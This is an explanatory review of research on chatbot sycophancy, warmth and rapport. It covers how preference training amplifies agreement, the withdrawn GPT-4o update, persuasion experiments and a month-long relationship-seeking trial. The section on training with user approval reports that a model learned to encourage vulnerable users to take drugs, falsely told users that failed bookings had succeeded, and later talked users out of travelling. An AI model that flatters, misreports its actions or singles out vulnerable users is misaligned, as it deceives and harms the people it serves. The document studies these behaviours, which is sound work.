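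The friendly chatbot's advantage in the task may not come from its tone, because it also repeated directions when someone seemed confused and occasionally mentioned landmarks, either of which could help a lost person. The result on satisfaction is more secure, and it is more worrying because people who found the embassy were not reliably more satisfied with the conversation than people who picked the wrong building. Nobody told them whether they were right, which is also normal when people ask a chatbot for advice. A developer who used their ratings to choose between chatbots would have learned a lot about the chatbots' manner but very little about their accuracy.

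### Predicting text that fits

A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of an existing text. Most texts keep to one style, so a model predicts better if it picks up the style of what came before. After "u coming tmrw?", the words "yh prob" are more likely than "I shall certainly attend", and training makes the model assign them a higher probability. When somebody types a message to a chatbot built on that model, the message becomes part of the text the model continues.

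Blevins and colleagues propose this as the cause of the convergence they measured. Their comparison of training stages supports the idea, since the versions that had only learned to continue text usually converged most. But it remains a hypothesis, because they didn't test whether changing the training texts changed convergence. They also found that when a model took over for one speaker, its first line tended to resemble that speaker's earlier lines more than the other speaker's, as a person's would. So the models were tracking which speaker they had replaced, rather than just copying the nearest words.

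On this account, a model can mirror a user without any wish to be liked. Yet someone who senses that a chatbot has adopted their way of talking may assume it is interested in them, as they would with a person. Blevins and colleagues expect humanlike convergence to make users trust models more, even unreliable ones. That worry is reasonable, but the companion chatbot experiment found no reliable gain in trust from added mirroring.

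Training models to predict text may also explain some of their agreement with users. People with similar writing styles often hold similar views, and a text that opens with a strong opinion often goes on to defend it. It is still unclear how much sycophancy comes from this stage of training rather than later ones.

### Rewarding replies that people prefer

After basic training, developers usually train a model further on human preferences. The standard method has three steps:

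1. Raters compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each reply a number, so that the gap between two numbers predicts how often raters prefer one reply to the other.
3. The developers adjust the chatbot to produce replies with high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

A mild preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the chatbot. Suppose a user has made a mistake, and the chatbot is equally likely to agree with the user or correct the mistake. Raters prefer the agreeing reply 60% of the time, or odds of 1.5 to 1. In the usual reward model, the difference in reward between the two replies is the natural logarithm of those odds, about 0.41.

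Training then multiplies the chatbot's original odds of agreeing with the mistake by e raised to the power of the reward gap divided by the penalty weight. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the exponent is about 4.1, and the multiplier is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. The chatbot's even odds become 58 to 1, so a 60% preference for agreement leads it to agree about 98% of the time.

The result depends heavily on the penalty weight and on how often the chatbot agreed with the mistake before training. At a weight of 1, it would agree 60% of the time, exactly as often as raters preferred agreement. If it originally agreed only once in 10,000 replies, the same training would still leave it agreeing less than 1% of the time. A model therefore has some protection only if it rarely agreed with the mistake before training.

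These formulas come from *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), where RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. They assume perfect optimisation and unlimited data, so real training will only approximate them. The general result is that training increases agreement when agreeing replies are over-represented among those with the highest rewards. Under weak optimisation, whether agreement increases depends on the average reward for each kind of reply. If optimisation is strong, a few agreeing replies with exceptionally high rewards can make training increase agreement, even if corrections score better on average.

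Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average.

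So on most questions the reward models scored the correction higher than agreement. When Shapira and colleagues selected the highest-scoring reply from increasingly large batches, agreement rose on the questions where it scored higher and fell on the others. Preference training therefore pushes a model towards agreement only on some questions, and a test that averages over all questions could miss that effect.

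Raters might prefer agreement for two reasons. A supportive reply may seem kinder, even to a rater who knows the user is wrong. Or the rater may share the user's mistake and think the agreeing reply is correct. In the second case, the bias should be worst when people rate replies to their own messages, because the rater and the user then have the same misconceptions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but have not tested it.

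They also derive a remedy, which is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward whenever a reply endorses a false belief. In the worked example, subtracting ln 1.5 would bring the odds back to even. Endorsement is hard to detect, however, because a reply can support a false belief by selective emphasis without stating it. Training against an unreliable detector may teach a model to agree in ways the detector misses.

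Mirroring a user's style and agreeing with the user's opinions thus seem to have partly different origins. In the dialogue experiments, instruction-tuned models matched their partners' style less than pretrained models did, whereas preference training can increase agreement. This offers some hope of keeping one and removing the other, but the two findings come from different models and different tests, and ChatGPT still converged heavily after its preference training. Preference training may also have contributed to the rise in relationship-seeking across models, and developers can add warmth directly by fine-tuning.

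### Training on users' approval

Paid raters are expensive, while chatbot users give feedback for free. Users also give the model information about themselves, which raters usually don't. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a model could learn to do with that information.

In these experiments, one language model played all the users and rated replies with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Repeated rounds of training pushed another model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, towards replies that earned approval. In one setting, users talked to a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drugs or violence, and some approved when it encouraged them to give in. The descriptions of these users included hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while those of the other users suggested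 independence.

Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the trained model learned to encourage those users and give the rest appropriate advice, because it could earn the most approval only by treating the two groups differently. In the terms used for human rapport, the model attended to its partners and adjusted to them. This made the harm possible, since a chatbot that gave everyone the same answer could not have singled out those users.

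The model also learned to deceive users when it booked tickets for them. The booking tool failed, and users who couldn't see the failure tended to disapprove if the model mentioned it. After training, the model often told them that the booking had succeeded.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety training into each round helped little, even when it made up 75% of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking task, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot began talking users out of travelling instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely detected the changes. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained therapy model scored no differently from the original.

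These experiments show what training on approval can produce, but not how often this happens in practice. The researchers set up the simulated users to approve of harmful encouragement, and acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic. The models were small by current standards, though the same behaviour emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues point to a study by Wen and colleagues from the same period, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real annotators about factual and coding questions. That supports part of the argument, but misleading an annotator about a piece of code is very different from encouraging a vulnerable person to take drugs.

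Later work with real users found milder effects. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users of the company's chatbot would mark a reply with a heart. They then trained three versions of a chatbot, giving this prediction no weight, some weight or three times that weight. All three versions were also rewarded for helpfulness and safety. Each then answered at least a million messages from the public.

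The version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more hearts than the version with none, and the middle version received 9.7% more. Hearts are rare, so the 28% increase raised the rate from about 1 in 1,000 replies to 1.3 in 1,000. The increases were greatest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, while its helpfulness score fell by 16% in the version with the most weight on hearts and by 4% in the middle version. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones.

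Training on users' heart reactions made Meta's chatbot less responsive in one respect. Users often leave a heart when they say goodbye, so the chatbot began to say goodbye too early, sometimes several times in a row to someone who was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version that wasn't. A therapist or a fraudster would ask more questions, because both want the person to keep talking. What a model learns from approval depends on when people express it, and a company that rewarded long conversations instead might get a much more attentive chatbot.

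The Meta trial doesn't settle whether real feedback can produce the targeting seen in the simulations. It compared kinds of conversation rather than kinds of user, so it could have missed harmful treatment of a small group of users.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

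The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably added to the problem because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. Memory also seemed to worsen sycophancy in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so generally. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on paying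 too much attention to short-term feedback.

This is OpenAI's early explanation of its own mistake, and the company did not publish an experiment separating the effects of the different changes. But the explanation fits the theory of preference training well. It also fits the embassy task result, since the measure OpenAI relied on was largely whether people enjoyed the conversation.

Before its release, the new version did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy and did not yet incorporate its research on mirroring and emotional reliance. Managers gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and released the model. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for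 sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's personality block a release even when the metrics look good.

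## Does a warm or agreeable model change minds more in a single conversation?

A conversation with a chatbot can influence someone in at least three ways. It can persuade them to adopt a new view, such as supporting a tax they had opposed. It can make them more certain of something they already believed, such as that their sister started the quarrel. Or it can lead them to follow advice, such as accepting an answer or rejecting a budget.

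Warmth and agreement may not affect all three in the same way. A friendly tone might help with any of them. Agreement should strengthen the views people already have, but it is poorly suited to changing them, because a chatbot that keeps agreeing with an opponent of the tax never argues for the tax.

### Moving people towards a new view

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on persuasion by chatbots, which involved 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the statements again. A control group had no such conversation, and the researchers measured persuasion as the difference between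 the two groups' final ratings.

Conversation was more persuasive than a fixed message. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 41% further. For GPT-4.5, the advantage was 52%. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. Responsiveness, in the sense of answering a person's own objections, may explain some of the advantage, but a nine-minute conversation also has room for many more arguments than a 200-word message.

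Hackenburg and colleagues then compared ways of making the models more persuasive. The average version moved opinions by 9.4 points, and these changes added to the effect:

| Change | Extra movement in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of about the same size | 3.50 |
| Choosing the most persuasive replies from openly available models | 2.32 |
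| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to persuade | 2.29 |
| Using ten times as much computing power in basic training | 1.59 |
| Choosing the most persuasive replies from commercial models | 0.63 |
| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.43 |

The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far each reply would change someone's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest. This method could select warm or flattering replies if those moved opinions. With the openly available models, the selected replies contained more factual claims, about one extra per conversation. A simpler method, training a model to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, did not reliably increase persuasion.

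The number of factual claims predicted persuasion well. Across the different instructions, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of opinion change. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors don't seem to explain the persuasion, since telling one of the Llama models to make things up increased its false claims without making it more persuasive.

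One of the eight sets of instructions was based on deep canvassing, a campaigning method in which canvassers listen without judging and swap personal experiences with the voter, much as therapists and interviewers build rapport. These instructions worked less well than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Models may be bad at deep canvassing, or sympathetic questions may leave less time for evidence.

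The small effect of personal information, 0.43 points, measures what a profile adds to an ordinary conversation. In some versions, the model received the participant's initial rating and their reasons for it, and in others it also had details such as age, gender and party. But every model could read and respond to whatever the participant typed, so we can infer little about how persuasive a model would be if it ignored its partner.

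Hackenburg and colleagues did not vary warmth, but Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) did in *Personalized to Persuade*, an experiment with 407 people in the UK. Participants read that experts in Harborview, a fictional city planning a flood barrier, had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. An assistant built on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks. It made the same arguments to everyone, but its tone was either warm or neutral, and it either did or did not explain the arguments through the participant's job, studies or hobbies.

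The neutral assistant that ignored people's backgrounds reduced confidence in the experts the most. Adding warmth alone or references to people's backgrounds alone made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive on a 100-point scale. Adding both made it about 3.6 points less persuasive than the neutral version, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

Warmth in this experiment was fairly superficial. The assistant opened with a phrase such as "Great question", praised the user and added emojis. The researchers had given participants a list of questions to ask, so it often praised people for questions they hadn't thought of themselves. It didn't know what participants had decided about the budget, and its instructions didn't tell it to respond to their feelings. As Yazan and colleagues suggest, people might well see such praise as a sales technique.

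The references to the person's background had a similar weakness. The assistant said it would explain things in terms of the person's field, then added about 21 words of analogy with no further argument. When the researchers controlled for the length and readability of the answers, the separate effects of warmth and tailoring were no longer statistically reliable. So the experiment is decent evidence that praise and emojis don't help persuasion, but weaker evidence that they harm it.

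Neither change affected how much people trusted the assistant. Trust was still linked to persuasion, but the direction depended on the kind of trust. Participants who considered the assistant more competent moved further from the experts. At the same level of perceived competence, those who felt more emotionally comfortable relying on it moved less. Participants reported their trust only after making their decisions, so these links can't show that trust affected persuasion.

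### Sycophancy in spoken conversations

Speaking aloud might build rapport better than typing. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people in the UK said whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. A control group then recorded their views alone, while everyone else talked to GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The model had instructions to maintain either that feminism had not gone far enough or that it had gone too far, or to take no particular position. It had no instructions to persuade anyone.

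The model still persuaded people. On an 11-point scale, the "not far enough" version moved opinions 0.96 points towards that position, and the "too far" version moved them 0.38 points towards "too far". Even the version without an assigned position moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough".

Gemini 2.5 Pro then classified each of the 452 conversations as sycophantic or not. A conversation counted as sycophantic if the chatbot reinforced the person's opinion and avoided genuinely challenging it, for example by softening its objections until they had no force. Sycophancy had no detectable link to how far opinions moved. But people in sycophantic conversations felt they agreed more with the chatbot, enjoyed the conversation more and found the chatbot more persuasive. People's impression of having been persuaded therefore appears to be a poor guide to whether their opinions changed.

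This is weak evidence that sycophancy has no effect on opinions. Frantzi and colleagues didn't decide which conversations would be sycophantic, and the chatbot may have flattered people most when they were resisting its arguments. If so, their resistance could have hidden any persuasive effect of the flattery.

Only about 40 of the 452 conversations were free of sycophancy, which also left little to compare the sycophantic ones with. Sycophantic conversations made up 98% of those with the version that had no assigned position and 87% of those with the other two. The estimate is compatible with an effect of around half a point in either direction, which is more than the whole effect of the "too far" version. It also seems to combine conversations that pushed people in opposite directions, so if sycophancy made both versions more persuasive, the two gains could partly cancel out.

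The versions differed more in how they dealt with people's reasons. When someone disagreed with it, the "not far enough" version addressed the reasons they had given in 83% of conversations, while the "too far" version did so in 25% and more often hedged or changed the subject. The "not far enough" version was also more persuasive, which would fit the idea that answering what people say persuades them better than pleasing them does. But the two versions defended different positions, and GPT-4o may have had better arguments for one of them.

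### Making people surer that they were right

Agreement has clearer effects when people ask whether they behaved well. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by comparing 11 leading models with people, and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often on average. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers vote on who is to blame in a dispute. Readers had blamed the writer in every case, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of them.

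Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of these disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, 800 participants recalled a dispute from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't.

In the imagined disputes, people who read an endorsement of their conduct felt more in the right, by 2.04 points on a seven-point scale in one experiment and 1.53 in the other. They were also 1.45 and 1.03 points less willing to apologise, change their behaviour or otherwise mend the relationship. For real disputes, the differences were 1.04 points in feeling in the right and 0.49 in willingness to mend the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had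 received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement.

The smaller effects in the third experiment are probably more realistic, because people had lived with those disputes and presumably already had firm views about them. Even so, eight exchanges with a chatbot changed those views by a notable amount. But the scales measured only people's intentions, and nobody checked whether they later made up with their friends.

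One of the experiments on imagined disputes varied agreement and tone separately, which few others have done. The 804 participants read a reply that was either warm and humanlike or neutral and machine-like, and either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. Tone had no detectable effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. Cheng and colleagues conclude that changing a chatbot's style is unlikely to undo the effects of sycophancy.

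If tone makes little difference, as this result suggests, a friendly reply can tell users they were wrong without weakening the message. The agreeing replies in the experiment were much less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which suggests that a friendly reply should include it. For example, a chatbot could sympathise with someone whose sister has stopped calling and still ask how the sister might describe the quarrel.

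Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those who thought it came from an AI trusted it less and rated it lower, but it influenced them just as much. The effects were stronger among people who saw the adviser as objective. Participants often described chatbots that agreed with them as fair or honest, although the chatbots were only repeating the participants' side of the story.

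The main limitation is that Cheng and colleagues compared people who were told they had behaved well with people who were told they had behaved badly, so the gap between the groups could come from either message. They had no neutral version, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval, and no group that thought about the dispute without a chatbot. So these experiments can't show whether people would have been better off with no advice at all.

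Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, provide one of the missing comparisons, with an ordinary chatbot. They randomly assigned 200 people to one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini and had them discuss social media moderation, the four-day week and a ban on single-use plastics. One version was the ordinary model, one was mildly sycophantic, one was strongly sycophantic, and an "objective" one was instructed to judge claims on their merits but remain respectful.

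Participants changed their opinion ratings in 36% to 39% of discussions, whichever version they talked to. Their confidence varied more, falling in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, 3.6% with the ordinary one and 9.7% with the strongly sycophantic one, so more agreement didn't consistently prevent a loss of confidence. The difference in confidence was borderline significant after Naveed and Fain corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested.

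The ordinary model may have been too similar to the sycophantic ones for this test to detect much. On standard tests in which 50% would be neutral, it agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time. Unlike Cheng and colleagues, Naveed and Fain didn't separate tone from agreement, so the objective version may have seemed colder as well as less willing to agree.

### Decisions with and without a chatbot

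In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 participants each make ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest, how much to give a stranger or how a share price would change. Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning. They then talked to an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic, or, in the no-advice group, decided without a chat.

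The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It flattered people, and it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported their initial leaning than one that opposed it. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% predicted that this would push people further in the direction they already favoured.

The chatbot made people's choices less extreme. After the chat, the gap between people who had initially leaned in opposite directions was 0.22 standard deviations smaller than among people who had no chat. It shrank reliably in ten of the 30 decisions and grew in only one. In tasks with a correct answer, people who had talked to the ordinary chatbot were somewhat more accurate.

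Agreement still mattered, because the more sycophantic version favoured supporting arguments by 59 percentage points, compared with 29 for the ordinary version, and brought people's choices together less. But even this version didn't make choices reliably more extreme than having no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbots' information outweighed their flattery. Someone deciding how much to invest may learn something useful from an adviser who mostly praises their plan but mentions one risk. Hackenburg and colleagues' finding about factual claims is consistent with this explanation.

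Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with criticism, while Conlon and Schwardmann also compared advice with no advice, so their results conflict less than they seem to. On the comparison they share, both teams found that more agreement leaves people closer to where they started. The decisions also differed. Few people have much pride at stake in a share price forecast, but someone who has stopped speaking to a friend has a reason to want to hear that they were right. Repeating the dispute experiment with an added group that received no reply would show how much of the difference between the two studies comes from the topic.

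Users appear to like chatbots to agree with them about as much as current models already do. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people rated agreeing replies 9% to 15% higher for quality than critical ones, trusted the chatbot 6% to 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Naveed and Fain's participants gave the objective version of the chatbot 3.7 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.5 for the strongly sycophantic one, but liked the ordinary version about as much as either sycophantic version. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

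This is roughly what one would expect if developers train models on people's preferences, since training would stop adding agreement once people no longer rewarded it. It also means a company has little commercial reason to make its chatbot more sycophantic, but may lose some goodwill by making it less so.

### Following advice

A change of opinion doesn't always lead to a change of decision. In the flood experiment, Yazan and colleagues also asked participants to approve or reject the budget before and after they talked to the assistant. Between 54% and 60% of those who first approved it rejected it after the conversation, while only 9.5% of those who first rejected it switched to approval.

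The warm and tailored versions changed these decisions as often as the plain one, even though the versions differed in how much they reduced people's confidence in the experts. This is perhaps because a few points of confidence seldom change a yes-or-no choice. More than half of the people who had sided with the experts stopped doing so after a short conversation with the plain chatbot, so warmth had little room to increase the effect. Some might have changed their minds anyway on a second look, since no comparison group reconsidered the budget without the assistant.

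The flood budget had no correct answer, so the experiment couldn't show whether warmth makes people follow bad advice. The same three researchers tested this with a quiz in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026). They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and showed them a chatbot's answer to each, which was right about half the time. One question was which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the Anopheles mosquito.

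Half the participants used a neutral chatbot. The other half used a warm one, which gave the neutral chatbot's answers rewritten with "Amazing question!" at the start, emojis and a friendly offer to discuss the topic further. All participants could look things up elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

When the chatbot was wrong, people were more likely to choose its answer if it was warm, and warmth roughly doubled the odds after adjustment for other differences. *The Decision to Verify* treats this as a sign that warmth specifically encourages people to accept errors, because the effect was statistically significant only when the chatbot was wrong.

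The figures don't support that reading very well. Warmth multiplied the odds of agreement by about 2.1 when the chatbot was wrong and by about 1.9 when it was right. The first estimate was narrowly significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.030), and the second narrowly missed it (p = 0.057). The simplest interpretation is that warmth, if it had any effect, made people a little more willing to accept whatever the chatbot told them. Whether warmth helped or harmed them would then depend on whether the chatbot was accurate.

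Warmth did not reliably reduce the number of questions people got right, even when the chatbot was wrong. Someone who rejects a wrong answer may still pick another wrong one, so agreeing with the chatbot more often doesn't necessarily mean making more mistakes. Warmth also did not reliably affect whether people checked the chatbot's answers, which depended mostly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 consulted ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never did. People who already trusted chatbots checked less.

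If responsiveness worked by lowering scrutiny here, people with the warm chatbot should have looked up fewer answers, but there was no clear sign that they did. They may still have judged the answers less critically once they had them. Only seven people mentioned the chatbot's warmth when asked how they had decided whether to trust it, and four of them counted it against the chatbot. One of the four complained that it was often wrong despite its cheerfulness.

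### Giving money when asked

Asking people for money is a better test of exploitation than a quiz, and a charity appeal is a harmless way to do it. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people talk for three minutes to a chatbot raising funds for an invented wildlife charity. The chatbot had eight versions, each combining an optimistic or pessimistic attitude, an authoritative or submissive manner, and emotional or rational appeals. Participants then received a notional €10 and said how much of it they would give.

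The amount donated did not differ reliably between the eight versions of the chatbot. People tended to give slightly more when the chatbot was pessimistic, though this difference was at the edge of statistical significance. But they trusted the pessimistic versions less and thought them less competent. If the difference in donations is real, guilt or sadness about the animals may have influenced people more than their opinion of the chatbot.

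Yet people gave about €0.97 more with each additional point of trust in the chatbot, and about €1.00 more with each additional point of felt closeness. Genç and colleagues measured trust and closeness after the donation, so these figures don't establish that rapport increased giving. Someone who has just donated has a reason to think well of the chatbot that asked for the money. Generous people may also be quicker both to trust and to give.

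None of the eight versions was designed to be warm or cold, and optimism is only a rough substitute for warmth, since an optimistic fundraiser can be brisk. The experiment is more useful as a warning against inferring causes from correlations, because closeness to the chatbot predicted generosity even though the chatbot's assigned personality had almost no effect on it.

### How much rapport can form in a few minutes?

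Most of these conversations lasted between three and twelve minutes, with an unfamiliar chatbot that participants would never use again, whereas romance fraudsters spend weeks on a target before asking for anything. The subjects, such as a flood budget in an invented city, were also rarely ones on which people long to be understood. In Reis's account of close relationships, a partner's response to the important parts of oneself matters most. The main exception is Cheng and colleagues' live conversations about real quarrels, in which the chatbot's agreement affected how people judged their own lives.

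Participants also rated the neutral assistant as fairly warm, at 4.49 on a seven-point scale in the flood experiment and 4.78 in the quiz. The experiments therefore compared moderately warm chatbots with warmer ones. People might respond quite differently to a cold or inattentive chatbot, but few would choose to use one.

The experiments could also have missed small effects. The flood experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of warmth on confidence in the experts only if that effect was at least about 9.5 points on the 100-point scale. Hackenburg and colleagues needed tens of thousands of participants to measure the 0.43 points that personal information added. If warmth added a similar amount, none of the smaller experiments would have found it, but a company or government talking to millions of people might still want it.

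Short experiments can assign tone and agreement separately and at random, which is much harder in a relationship that develops over weeks. They have shown that a chatbot needs very little rapport to change political opinions or to turn people against a panel of experts. But a political argument includes reasons that the listener can weigh. When a new friend abroad writes that customs officers have seized his luggage and he needs €2,000, the recipient can only judge whether he is telling the truth. Rapport may matter far more for such a request. Testing this would require an experiment in which people get to know a chatbot well before it asks them for anything.

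## What do weeks of conversation with a relationship-seeking model do?

In spring 2025, about 2,000 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some of the chatbots behaved as if they wanted to be the user's friend, while others kept their distance. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used these conversations to study relationship-seeking in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. Their definition covers humour, simulated emotion, claims of personal experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of investment in the user.

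### Setting the level of friendliness

The simplest way to make a chatbot friendlier is to give it a written instruction, but users can undo that by asking for something else. When simulated users told such chatbots to act more like a tool, or more like a close friend, the chatbots' behaviour shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale. Kirk and colleagues needed a level of friendliness that participants couldn't change, so they used a steering vector. When given the same requests, the steered model shifted by less than 0.25 points.

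Inside a language model, each piece of text becomes a long list of numbers, which the model's layers transform one after another. A steering vector is another list of the same length. At one layer, the researchers replaced the model's own numbers, a, with:

a + λv

Here v is the steering vector and λ (lambda) is its strength. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. Positive values make it more relationship-seeking, and negative values make it colder and more formal.

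To find v, Kirk and colleagues had language models write thousands of example exchanges, each with one relationship-seeking reply and one relationship-avoiding reply. They then adjusted v until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made the relationship-avoiding replies more likely. They did not change the underlying model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. If a widower wrote about the envelopes he dreads, the reply at +1 might be "I've been worrying about you since yesterday", while the reply at −1 might just be "Which forms have you received?"

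In a preliminary study, 297 people rated conversations at different strengths of the vector (λ). The model seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, and its replies remained about as coherent. But its sycophancy score on standard tests also rose, from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = +1.5. The trial used a narrower range, −1 to +1, but people with a more relationship-seeking model probably also had a more sycophantic one, and the results can't show which quality they were responding to.

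### The four-week trial

Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each participant a chatbot with one of five strengths of relationship-seeking: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. Half the participants discussed emotional subjects, such as their health, career or relationships, and half debated UK policy with a chatbot that argued in favour of each proposal. For half the participants, the chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations; for the rest, it started afresh every day. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 1,820 completed the study.

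Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered further questions about a month later. They came from the same pool of volunteers, but the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two studies, so comparisons between one conversation and twenty are less reliable than those within the trial.

The main analysis compared the two relationship-seeking settings with the two relationship-avoiding ones. Most ratings were on a scale from 0 to 100, and these were the average differences:

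| Rating | Relationship-seeking instead of relationship-avoiding | Emotional instead of political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | +0.6 (not reliable) |
| Likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not reliable) | −4.3 |
| Felt understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfortable with self-disclosure | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| More a friend than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |

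The figures in the middle column are differences between a friendly chatbot and a deliberately distant one. Making an ordinary chatbot a little friendlier would presumably have a smaller effect.

The chatbot's manner had the most effect on how people saw it, while the topic had more effect on how much they relied on it and disclosed to it. The reliance questions covered whether people wished they could discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions, and whether they had acted on its advice or used its information. Someone who has spent a week discussing insomnia has more advice to act on than someone who has debated rail fares, so part of the topic's effect on reliance may reflect how much advice the conversations contained.

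Memory made little difference to liking or attachment, even though people clearly noticed it. When asked whether the chatbot seemed to remember earlier conversations, people whose chatbot had memory gave an average rating of 83.6, compared with 33.0 among those whose chatbot had none. A friendly manner also created some impression of memory, since people whose chatbot had none rated the relationship-seeking versions about 13 points more personalised than the relationship-avoiding ones.

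### Liking and wanting

Research on addiction distinguishes "liking", the pleasure of an experience, from "wanting", the drive to have it again. They usually occur together, but a gambler may keep returning to a slot machine that is no longer fun. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by how likeable and engaging people found the chatbot after each conversation. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress, or how sad people felt each week that their conversations had finished.

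In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the difference was only 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions had fallen slightly and ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones had risen. A developer who compares models in single conversations, as preference training usually does, will therefore overestimate how much people will prefer the more relationship-seeking model after a month.

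Separation distress, the measure of wanting, followed a different course. It averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions, and it rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions, faster with the friendlier ones. Most of this rise came in the final week, when the question was about losing the chatbot for good and not just for the weekend. People would naturally be sadder about that, so the rise doesn't by itself show a growing craving.

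At the end of the study, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or leave immediately. Saying goodbye earned no extra money, but 44% did it. The rate was highest for moderately relationship-seeking versions, but many people also said goodbye to the coldest one, and the friendly and distant versions did not reliably differ overall. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single conversation. Some companion apps already exploit goodbyes by sending messages that press users to stay.

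The researchers also sorted participants by how each person's liking and wanting changed over the month. Both rose in 45% of people and fell in 18%. Another 14% liked the chatbot more without becoming sadder to leave it. The remaining 23% became sadder to leave it while liking it less, a pattern Kirk and colleagues describe as a signal of dependency.

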